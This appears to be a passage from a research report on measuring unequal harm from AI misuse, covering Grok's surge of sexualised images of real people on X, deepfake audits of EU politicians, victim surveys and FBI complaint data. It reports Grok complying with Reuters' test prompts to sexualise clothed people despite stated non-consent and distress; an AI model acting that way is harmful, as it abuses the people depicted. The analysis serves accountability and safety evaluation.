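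### What these experiments add to refusal tests, and what they cost

Experiments on recipients can reveal unequal harm even when a model treats every target alike. Suppose a model writes scam texts equally readily for use against people aged 18 to 24 and people over 45. A matched-prompt test would find no difference. But if those groups fell for the texts at the rates in the review of text-message scams, 4.17 and 25 per cent, the same number of texts sent to each group would deceive six times as many people over 45. The earlier formula for harm to a group counts every harmful answer as a success, so this difference is part of the harm per success.

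Refusal tests are still needed alongside these experiments. Even a convincing scam does no damage if the model never writes it, and an experiment with recipients cannot show how often a model would refuse. Developers also cannot simply block every message that deceives people. Heiding and Lermen point out that a scam and a legitimate message can have the same wording, so the harm may depend on who sends it as well as who reads it.

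Measuring differences between groups takes many participants. If 11 per cent of older people and 5.5 per cent of younger people clicked, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Also comparing people by income or loneliness would require more participants. Researchers also need time to get ethical approval and recruit people, while developers replace their models within months. The AI partner in the week-long friendship experiment ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long out of date by the end of 2026.

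Realistic experiments usually require deception, which can hurt people even when they lose no money. After learning the truth about the AI partner, one participant told Gressel and colleagues, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers had an ethics board's approval, monitored the chats for signs of distress and let participants delete their data afterwards. They reported no adverse events, but they had screened people for severe distress beforehand, which may have excluded some of the people a real scammer could exploit most easily. Such screening can make a scam look less dangerous than it is.

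Comparable experiments on other kinds of misuse would be unacceptable. Researchers can explain a fake offer of free coffee a moment after sending it, but they cannot send a woman a fake nude of herself or weeks of threats to measure how badly she is affected. Evidence about those harms has to come from abuse that has already happened.

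## Observations of sexualised images made by Grok and hosted on deepfake sites

In the weeks around New Year 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people in public, where researchers could count them. xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has its own account, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask for an edit and see the result in the same thread. Several teams measured what share of Grok's images were sexualised. Their results range from 3 to 65 per cent, although they all studied the same account within about three months.

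### The surge on X and the restrictions

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps an abuser used to take to make and spread a fake nude: finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, an abuser could do all of this with one reply to Grok.

According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI introduced a mode for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025, and requests for Grok's X account to undress people escalated throughout December. DW reports that a button for editing images appeared late that month. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, reports that Grok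 posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). The following week it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Sexualised deepfakes of famous women remained on Grok for months, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

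### Why the measured share ranges from 65 to 3 per cent

The highest figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. Red Hot Cyber reports that a language model sorted the images and people checked those of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample (65 per cent), including 101 of likely children (0.5 per cent). Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that makes about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them showing children.

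Sampling error hardly affects the larger total, because the 65 per cent has a margin of less than one point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 cases, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The definition of a sexualised image matters more than either margin. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of an adult in swimwear would qualify even if that adult had requested the picture.

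Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European organisation AI Forensics, studied about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, so mostly from before the surge. A Google model classified 53 per cent of the images as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and 81 per cent of those showed women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares.

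Fontana and colleagues collected their data later, from 19 February to 27 March, and used a much narrower definition. They used ten accounts to visit Grok's replies page at random times and gathered about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve images from 50,041. A conversation counted only if the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had supplied one. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041.

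| Study | Period | What counted | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec to about 8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone | 20,000 images | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | People in minimal attire | About 20,000 images | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | 525,000 images | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb to 27 Mar | Intimate images of real people, explicitly requested | 50,041 conversations with an image | 2.94–3.05% |

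The first three studies agree better than their headline figures suggest. Of Bouchaud's images, 53 per cent showed minimal attire and 81 per cent of those showed women, so about 43 per cent of all the images showed women in minimal attire. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images were of women. That is a little over 40 per cent of 4.6 million. Both percentages are close to the 41 per cent that Conger and colleagues found. However, all three teams relied on AI models to sort the images, so their results could share some errors.

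Timing probably explains much of the remaining gap. AI Forensics found that fewer than 10 per cent of the images Grok made on X on 13 and 14 January showed minimal attire, compared with around half at the turn of the year. That is at least a fivefold fall, compared with the roughly 22-fold gap between 65 and 3 per cent. The fall came after X began charging for image generation and around the time it announced the ban on bikini edits. The craze may also have been fading by then, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the fall was due to new safeguards.

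A stricter definition lowers the rate further. If Fontana and colleagues had relied on their AI model without a human check, they would have reported 5.3 per cent instead of 3.05 per cent. They used only one reviewer, to limit how many people saw the images, and that reviewer may have wrongly counted some images and missed others. Three researchers who labelled a smaller sample sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person.

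Consent is harder still to establish. In 57 of the 1,526 conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving these out gives the lower figure of 2.94 per cent. But a user can lie about this, and someone who asks for an edit of a friend may have the friend's permission. The other studies did not separate consensual from non-consensual images. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) describes the Center's three million images as non-consensual, but the Center's definition is not enough to establish this. Many of the images surely were non-consensual, since users typically prompted Grok under other people's posts.

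The same cases can produce different rates depending on the denominator. The 1,526 confirmed conversations are 3.05 per cent of those with a retrievable image, but about 0.075 per cent of all the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected. The people who made the requests were 4.2 per cent of the users who asked for images. A company that wanted to look safe could publish the 0.075 per cent figure, which would be accurate.

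These percentages don't measure the volume of abuse, since 3 per cent of a million images (30,000) is more than half of 50,000 (25,000). The volume seems to have fallen after January. At least a quarter of the messages to Grok in Bouchaud's sample asked for an image, but Grok made an image in only 2.5 per cent of the later conversations. These two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the first counts requests, some of which produce no image, and the second counts only conversations in which Grok made one.

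### The people in the images

Fontana and colleagues used a model to classify the people in these images by their appearance, not their gender identity. It labelled 80.9 per cent as feminine-presenting and 19.1 per cent as masculine-presenting. The labels are reliable, since people who checked 200 of them agreed with 99.5 per cent. The result matches Bouchaud's 81 per cent, although the two studies used different definitions and covered different months.

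Bouchaud's figures suggest that the imbalance arose partly because Grok made more images of women and partly because a larger share of those images were revealing. Women appeared in 74 per cent of the images that showed a person. If the rest showed men, about 60 per cent of the images of women showed minimal attire, compared with about 40 per cent of the images of men.

Both datasets contain only images that Grok made and omit the requests it refused, so the split is not evidence that Grok was more likely to comply with requests to undress women. It could arise because users asked mostly for images of women, as in the earlier example of an image generator that refuses equally often for everyone.

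Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women and minors* (2026) comes closest to counting attempts. In ten minutes on 2 January, reporters found 102 requests to put people in bikinis. Most targeted young women, and a few targeted men, celebrities, politicians and, in one case, a monkey. This supports the explanation that women received more attempts, but the count covers a single short period. It also probably missed many requests, since Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* estimates an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days.

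The women also looked younger, with a median apparent age of 22.5 in Bouchaud's sample, compared with 31.5 for the men. Two per cent of all the images seemed to show someone aged 18 or under, but this includes children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked that subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 per cent of the sample. The Center's rate for sexualised images of children was more than three times as high. The Center used a broader definition and covered the surge itself, but AI estimates of teenagers' ages are also unreliable.

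The share of targets who were private people is less certain. Fontana and colleagues classified 22.7 per cent of targets as private people, 25.1 per cent as content creators and 23.9 per cent as celebrities. But their model assigned the correct public role only 52 per cent of the time, often confusing private people with content creators. They consider 22.7 per cent a conservative estimate because some private people may have been placed in other categories, but this holds only if the model made that mistake more often than it labelled other people as private. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in just 6 per cent of images, but that is a share of all the images Grok made, including harmless ones.

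No single celebrity accounted for much of the abuse. The singer Billie Eilish and the actress Sydney Sweeney were the most frequent named targets, and each appeared in 28 of the 1,526 conversations. Donald Trump appeared in 20, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

The requests were much more concentrated among users. Of the 839 people who made them, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56.2 per cent of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3 per cent, an average of about 34 cases each over 37 days in the sampled conversations alone. If X had suspended those nine accounts at the start and their owners had not returned, it would have prevented about a fifth of the confirmed cases without making the model better at refusing.

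A test of refusals that covered only requests for bikinis or nudity would have missed much of this misuse. Only 5.2 per cent of the conversations involved a change into a bikini or other swimwear, while 54.1 per cent involved some other or broader change to a sexualised outfit. Users also asked for transparent fabric, different poses and larger body parts. They may have moved away from bikinis because X had restricted them, although there is no comparable data from before the ban.

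### What xAI had tested beforehand

xAI published safety results for several versions of Grok in the five months before the surge. None of the tests involved giving Grok a photograph of a real person and asking for an edit.

xAI's main misuse test for Grok first appeared in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). xAI wrote requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into several languages to make thousands of queries, and had another model judge the answers. Grok answered so few that the published answer rate was 0.00. Filters also blocked some requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

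xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists the 12 kinds of crime that the test covered. Three concern children: making or distributing abuse material, sexual exploitation, and enticement. The rest include violence, hacking, drugs and weapons. Sexual images of adults made without their consent are not on the list. The published rate was again 0.00, which would have been just as low if Grok had agreed to every request for a fake nude of a woman.

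xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, the last card before the surge. xAI wrote that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode" and gave answer rates of 5 and 7 per cent for its two versions. It also disclosed that earlier cards had mistakenly reported results for the English prompts alone. The new rates were therefore not comparable with the old 0.00. The card gave error rates for the biology and chemistry filters, but none for the filter on child sexual abuse material.

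xAI's release rules had the same gap. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. The framework focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. xAI (2025) updated the framework's successor on 30 December, the day before the surge, and kept both limits.

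xAI had reason to consider intimate images. It had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which, as AI Forensics points out, names non-consensual intimate images as a risk that developers should identify. xAI may have run tests of image editing that it did not publish. But the published results could not have warned anyone outside the company.

The Grok episode is only partly an example of an average hiding harm to a group. xAI combined several crimes into one rate, but the relevant abuse was not among them, so breaking the rate down by target would not have revealed it. The company needed a separate test of image editing, and even one overall compliance rate from that test would probably have revealed the problem.

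After X announced its restrictions, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of clothed colleagues and friends and asked for sexualised versions, sometimes adding that the person did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 prompts, according to TechStory. In a second batch, Reuters counted 29 sexualised results from 43 prompts and could not say whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok or chance. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.1, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts.

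At a compliance rate as high as the first batch's, even five prompts would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Grok also complied when the target was a man. In one exchange in Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images*, it put a man in a small bikini after the reporter stressed that the man did not consent, and it continued after being told he was crying.

The Reuters test cannot show whether Grok protected vulnerable people less than others. Of the 45 successful prompts, 31 described the person as particularly vulnerable, for example as a survivor of abuse, but TechStory does not say how many of the ten failed prompts did so. Depending on that number, Grok complied with between 76 and 100 per cent of the prompts about people described as vulnerable and between 58 and 100 per cent of the rest.

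xAI's testing changed little in its next published card. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) repeated the same text-based refusal test, again with a rate of 0.00, and reported no test of photo editing. Yet by then the model could call Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, when people used it on X or Grok's website. In the later SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which carries the developer's new name, the section on output safety has headings for general refusals, child safety and weapons.

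### Searching deepfake sites for politicians

The Grok studies counted images, so they cannot show what proportion of women or men were targeted. Researchers need a list of people to check before they can calculate that. Agora Digital Transformation, a German think tank, used lists of elected politicians.

In July 2026, Shultz searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or intrusive photographs of women. Shultz linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. After adjusting for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, Shultz estimated that women's odds of being linked to it were 33 times men's. Women in senior posts, such as ministers and party leaders, had higher odds than other women.

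In a second audit, reported in *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites in September for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men.

These figures do not mean that one woman in six has a fake nude online. The audits count politicians "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and the second audit breaks this down:

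| What the search found | Members of the European Parliament |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery that was still online | 8 |
| A page with the member's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app | 22 |
| A working page, source material or a forum request under the member's name | 11 |
| A search result for a page that no longer existed | 37 |
| A search result for a site that the authorities had seized | 26 |

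The rows add up to 104 because many of the 50 politicians appear in more than one. The 37 dead results are the weakest evidence, since the content may never have existed. Shultz and colleagues note that some sites misuse politicians' names just to attract visitors from search engines. The pages that pair a portrait with a nudification app are more worrying because they give visitors both the photograph and the tool, but they do not show that anyone has made an image this way.

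All eight members with live manipulated imagery were women. If the 46 women are one in six, the Parliament has roughly 276 women, so about one in 35 had such imagery online. Women hold fewer than 40 per cent of the seats, so if men and women had been equally likely to appear in live images, the chance of all eight being women would have been about one in 2,000. The difference between women and men therefore does not depend on the looser categories.

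The size of the difference is probably less certain. Some of the sites specialise in intrusive photographs of women, so the search was more likely to find women than men. In the national audit, eight of the nine men appeared only in dead search results, which suggests the gap in live material could be wider than 33 to 1. With so few men, however, one or two more cases would change the ratio considerably.

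Shared names are another possible source of error. When Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, seven matched real adult performers. That is close to the rate found for women in the national parliaments, so the finding depends on how well the coders distinguished politicians from people with the same name. Mistakes are less likely for live images that use a politician's likeness or pages that show her official portrait.

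The audits cover politicians, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate for women in general. Politicians' photographs are easy to find and people search for their names, while fake images of an abuser's former partner may be shared only in a private chat. The audits also record only whether a person appears, so a woman with one fake image counts the same as a woman with a thousand.

### Private images and the effect of a single model

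Researchers could measure Grok's output on X only because it was public. They cannot see most of what people make on Grok's website or with apps on their own computers. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. This content was much more explicit than the images on X. AI Forensics does not say in its brief how it sampled the conversations, so they are not a measure of private use.

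Private images may also have a different mix of targets. Shultz cites research by AI Forensics on image-editing tools shared on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models. AI Forensics estimated that 95 per cent of attempts to sexualise someone targeted women, compared with 81 per cent in the public Grok images. The public edits included jokes about famous men, which may explain part of the difference.

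Many victims do not appear in any dataset. A woman may not know that a colleague has made a fake nude of her, and researchers who find the picture usually cannot identify her. Surveys reach some of the victims missing from public data. In one by RMIT University, men reported more abuse than women did. Deleted images are also missing. Fontana and colleagues lost 1,436 conversations because the media had disappeared, and if X or its users removed the worst images first, the remaining sample is milder than what people saw.

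X's own records could fill some of these gaps by letting researchers count refused requests and calculate a real compliance rate for each group, but X has refused researchers access. Fontana and colleagues applied under European law in late 2025 and used their own accounts after X refused. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes a similar refusal to AlgorithmWatch, which wanted to study nudification tools advertised on the network.

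Those other tools make it hard to say how much harm Grok added. Some of its users would have found another way to make the images, and the Agora audits do not identify the model behind each one. But Grok's output was far larger than the collection on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material. Conger and colleagues report that the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, though videos take more effort than single images, so the totals are not directly comparable. The fourteenfold rise in Grok's images after Musk's post suggests that an easy public tool created new demand as well as meeting existing demand.

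It is also doubtful that a better internal test result would have stopped the release. In both frameworks, xAI wrote that it monitored Grok's public activity on X and responded rapidly to risks. Requests to undress people had been appearing there throughout December, but X did not restrict image generation until at least 8 January. On 2 January, Reuters reported, Musk was answering bikini edits with laughing emojis. The company seems to have had plenty of evidence by then.

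A published number might have given regulators and journalists something to act on before the feature reached the public. AI Forensics released its first figures on 5 January, a few days before X introduced the paywall. But France had already opened an investigation on 2 January, and victims were complaining publicly, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these led X to act.

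## What victims report in surveys and fraud complaints

Surveys and complaints to the authorities can reveal abuse that never appears in public. In a survey published in November 2026, men were more than twice as likely as women to report being abused with AI-made sexual images. By contrast, most of Grok's sexualised images showed women, and nearly all the politicians researchers found on deepfake sites were women.

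### A survey that found more male victims

Researchers led by RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. They counted as victims of AI-generated image-based abuse anyone who said that someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to release one. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7 per cent had experienced this abuse since turning 18. The rate was 10.2 per cent among men and 3.8 per cent among women.

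If half the sample were men, those rates would mean about 370 male and 140 female victims. The margins of error would be about one percentage point for men and 0.6 for women, so chance does not explain the difference.

Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. If the average female victim suffered about 2.7 times as much harm as the average male victim, harm per person would be equal for men and women. Xinhua gives no figure for how much worse the effects on women were, so either sex could bear more harm overall.

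The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) adds that rates were also higher among younger people, disabled people and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. Google, which makes image generators, paid for the research. Its safety researchers also collaborated on the wider project, according to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*. Google's involvement is a possible conflict of interest, although the finding that one adult in 15 is a victim is unfavorable to the industry.

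Whether men or women report more abuse depends on what a survey counts. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about intimate images that someone had taken, made, shared or threatened to share without their consent, with or without AI. Men and women reported this at similar rates, but women reported greater harm. RMIT University's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* covers only sextortion, in which someone threatens to share intimate images unless the victim pays or meets other demands. Men were more likely than women to report it.

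| What counted | People surveyed | Share affected | Men and women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made intimate images, including threats | Over 7,200 adults in three countries | 7% | 10.2% of men, 3.8% of women | Xinhua |
| Any intimate images, including threats | Over 16,000 adults in ten countries | 22.6% | Similar rates | Umbach and colleagues |
| Threats to share intimate images | Over 16,000 adults in ten countries | 14.5% | Higher among men | RMIT University |

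The results differ for the still wider category of technology-facilitated sexual violence, which also includes online sexual harassment and exploitation. *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) cites research showing that women suffer it at much higher rates than men.

The overall rate of 7 per cent is also much higher than an earlier estimate. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that 2.2 per cent of adults in ten countries had been victims of fake intimate images. Cheaper and better tools may have caused a real increase, but the two surveys covered different countries and may have asked different questions.

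### Why the survey and the audits disagree

*Traces of Abuse* (2026) notes that image-based abuse often happens without the victim's knowledge, and Nicola Henry, who led the RMIT survey, says the true scale may be greater for this reason. But women would have to be far less aware than men for this to explain the disagreement. If every male victim knew about the abuse, 63 per cent of female victims would have to be unaware of it for women's true rate to equal men's. On the same assumption, if women were four times as likely as men to be victims, roughly the ratio of women to men in the Grok images, their true rate would be about 41 per cent and nine in ten female victims would not know. Unawareness could plausibly hide an equal rate, but it is unlikely to hide a fourfold difference.

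Sextortion of men could explain much of the rest. Someone who demands money to keep a fake nude private has to tell the victim about it, but a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his own use doesn't have to tell her. If men receive more of the threats and more of the secret images are of women, a survey will find most of the male victims but miss many of the female ones. A search of public websites would do the opposite, because an extortionist who publishes the image can no longer use it as a threat.

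Some evidence suggests that sextortion mostly affects men. Policing Insight describes a campaign by Australia's online safety regulator that is aimed mainly at men and uses AI-generated videos of attractive women luring them into scams. But threats would have to add 6.4 percentage points to the rate for men to explain the whole gap in the RMIT survey, which is a lot given that only 14.5 per cent of adults in the ten-country survey reported sextortion of any kind.

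Some men may have answered yes because of experiences that the researchers did not mean to count. For example, an extortionist can claim to have a fake nude that does not exist. Döring and Le (2026) also distinguish deepfakes of real people from synthetic pornography that resembles nobody. A man who sent money to a scammer who posed as a woman and used AI-made nudes as bait might report abuse with AI-made images, even though none of the images showed him.

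Careless answers can also inflate the reported rate of a rare experience. Suppose the survey had one yes-or-no question for each of the three forms of abuse. Someone who clicked at random would have a seven in eight chance of saying yes to at least one. If just under 8 per cent of men and no women clicked at random, the rate for men would rise from 3.8 to 10.2 per cent. Such a large difference in carelessness seems unlikely, and the researchers may have screened for careless answers, but a smaller difference could explain part of the gap.

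*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,000 people in the same three countries, 3.2 per cent of whom admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Men, younger adults and disabled people were more likely to admit it, and the same groups were more likely to report being victims. Careless clicking would produce this pattern, but so would groups of young men making fake images of one another.

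The survey and the audits also cover different people. The audits searched for politicians, whose enemies may want to humiliate them in public, and Grok's users mostly edited pictures already posted on X. The survey covered ordinary adults, who may be more likely to be targeted by an extortionist than by a troll. Women could therefore face most of the public abuse and men most of the private threats.

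Separate rates for making, sharing and threatening would resolve much of the disagreement between the survey and the audits. If men reported more threats while women reported more images made or shared, both sources would be accurate about different kinds of abuse. Higher rates among men for all three would be harder to reconcile with what Grok's users asked for.

### Harassment of young women, teenagers and activists

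Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, and the End Violence Against Women coalition reported on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 women aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026) gives these results:

| Experience | All women | Women aged 16 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based sexual abuse | 18% | 31% |
| Online harms suggesting coercive control, stalking, monitoring or harassment | 21% | 30% |
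| Doxing (someone sharing their address, phone number or similar details) | 4% | 9% |

Young women reported more of each kind of abuse despite having had fewer years to experience it. Women aged 16 to 24 make up about an eighth of British women over 15, so the sample probably included about 250 of them. That would put the 95 per cent interval for doxing at roughly 6 to 13 per cent. The survey was not limited to abuse involving AI and included no men, so it cannot show how much of the abuse AI caused or whether women suffered more of it than men.

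The RMIT survey asked only about abuse since the age of 18, so it leaves out fake nudes that classmates made of respondents at school. A nationally representative survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 covers some of this earlier abuse. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* reports that AI featured in more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse.

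That survey's headline rate includes teenagers who had not been victims of sexual abuse involving AI themselves but had a close friend who had. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse* (2026), on the Australian MP's website, gives the rate as at least one in 25. If each teenager had four close friends and cases were independent, a rate of one in 25 would mean that only about one in 120 had been a victim. The page also cites the study's comparison with "at least one young person in every Australian Year 12 classroom", but that person may only have a close friend who was a victim.

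General surveys reach too few politicians, journalists or activists to compare them with other people. If one woman in 500 had such a job, a sample of 2,000 women would include about four. To estimate how often journalists are victims, researchers have to recruit them specifically.

Individual cases show how much a yes-or-no question can leave out. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) describes the case of Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist whose organisation persuaded payment companies to act against games with rape content. Some gamers retaliated with eight months of abuse. They made a deepfake sex video of her and AI images of her being tortured and murdered, and used Grok to undress her in images. They also threatened to rape and kill her, and published her and her colleagues' home addresses.

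Her case also falls into several categories of misuse. A test of sexual imagery would cover the video but not the murder scenes, and a test of threatening messages would cover neither.

### AI-related fraud in the FBI's complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from people who believe they are victims of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* was the first to give losses from AI-related crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 per cent of the losses.

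| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related, aged 60 and over | 3,143 | $352 million | $112,000 |
| AI-related, everyone else | 19,221 | $541 million | $28,000 |
| All online crime, aged 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |
| All online crime, everyone else | 807,331 | $13.1 billion | $16,000 |

About a quarter of Americans are 60 or over. By these figures, they filed about half as many AI-related complaints per person as everyone else, but their complaints involved four times as much money on average, so they lost about twice as much per person. The earlier phishing experiment could not have shown this because it did not measure what happened after the click.

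The high average probably comes partly from a small number of very large losses. Of all complainants aged 60 and over, 12,444 (about 6 per cent) lost more than $100,000, and the average loss was $38,500. The typical older victim of an AI-related scam may have lost far less than $112,000.

Investment fraud accounted for 4,356 of the AI-related complaints and $632 million (71 per cent) of the losses. The FBI does not break down AI-related investment fraud by age, but across all investment fraud, people aged 60 and over lost about $208,000 per complaint, compared with $92,000 for everyone else. Older people may lose more because they have more savings.

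Business fraud does not explain the difference. Businesses can lose large sums to emails that impersonate a manager, and a person over 60 who reports such a loss for an employer counts as an older complainant. But the losses in AI-related complaints of this type totalled only $30 million. Even if older people had filed all of these complaints, removing them would lower the group's average only from $112,000 to about $107,000.

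Calls that imitate a relative in distress, which were very persuasive in the earlier phone experiment, accounted for just over $5 million of the reported losses. A developer that ranked scams by these losses would spend most of its effort on investment fraud and very little on calls from people posing as grandchildren.

### Sextortion looks different in complaints and in dollars

The FBI's table on sextortion, which is not limited to cases involving AI, shows how money can hide harm to the young:

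| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People under 20 filed nearly twice as many complaints as people aged 60 and over, but lost less than a tenth as much money. The United States has about 30 million people aged 13 to 19 and more than 80 million aged 60 and over, so if nearly all the under-20s who complained were teenagers, they filed about five times as many complaints per person as the older group.

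A teenager with $100 cannot lose $2,000, so dollar losses can understate the harm. Some criminals demand more sexual images instead of money, and a child who complies adds nothing to the losses. The FBI also describes a violent online group that coerces children into harming themselves on live video, sometimes until they die, and these statistics could record such a death as a loss of zero dollars.

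The AI-related complaints follow the same pattern. People aged 17 or under filed 355 of them (1.6 per cent) but reported only about $126,000 in losses (0.014 per cent of the total). Across all ages, harassment and stalking accounted for 763 complaints and 0.16 per cent of the losses. A developer who looked only at financial losses could conclude that AI hardly affects children or stalking victims.

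Counting complaints would correct some of this, but one person's lost retirement savings would count the same as a threatening message that someone ignored. Voce and Morgan, two Australian criminologists, argue that financial loss is too narrow a measure of cybercrime. They built an index that compares the severity of 17 types of cybercrime, using victims' own reports of practical, health, social, financial and legal effects. The index could distinguish between two crimes that cost the same amount but affected people's health very differently.

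### What complaint figures leave out

Most victims never file a complaint. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the fraud losses recorded by the FBI are probably only a fraction of the true total. The Refuge survey found that most women who had experienced online abuse did not report it to a platform or the police. Of those who went to the police, 17 per cent said nobody had investigated. In the ten-country survey by Umbach, Henry and Beard, 30.9 per cent of victims of image-based abuse had told nobody. *Cybercrime in Australia 2024*, an Australian Institute of Criminology survey of 10,335 people, found that victims of cybercrime in general also seldom seek formal help.

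Surveys suggest far more abuse than complaints record. If the American rate in the RMIT survey was close to the average of 7 per cent, roughly 18 million American adults have experienced abuse with AI-made intimate images. In 2025 the FBI received 1,764 AI-related complaints of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking, and many of these may have had nothing to do with intimate images. The survey covers all the years since people turned 18 and may overstate the rate, but neither comes close to explaining the difference.

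Under-reporting distorts a comparison between groups only if some groups report a smaller share of crimes than others. People aged 60 and over filed about half as many AI-related complaints per person as everyone else. If they were less than half as likely to report an AI-related crime, they would have experienced more of these crimes per person. Teenagers may be especially reluctant to report sextortion, since the FBI says shame and fear often stop victims from seeking help. If so, the true difference between teenagers and older people is larger than the difference in complaints.

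The age groups in the FBI's main table add up to 789,768 complaints, which leaves about 219,000, or 22 per cent, with no age, so some older people must be counted in the "everyone else" rows above. At least 10,000 sextortion complaints also have no age.

The recorded age may also not be the victim's, because it is the age of the person who files the complaint, who may be a parent or grandparent. People aged 60 and over filed only 94 of the 7,239 complaints about crimes against children but reported 87 per cent of the money lost. A table of complainants by age therefore cannot show exactly how much harm each age group suffered.

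The label "AI-related" is uncertain too. The FBI uses it when a complaint contains a reference to AI. A lonely man who never suspected that his online girlfriend was a chatbot would not mention AI, so his case would not get the label. The label could also cover a scam that promised profits from an "AI trading system" but involved no AI. Some of the $632 million in investment losses may come from scams like this.

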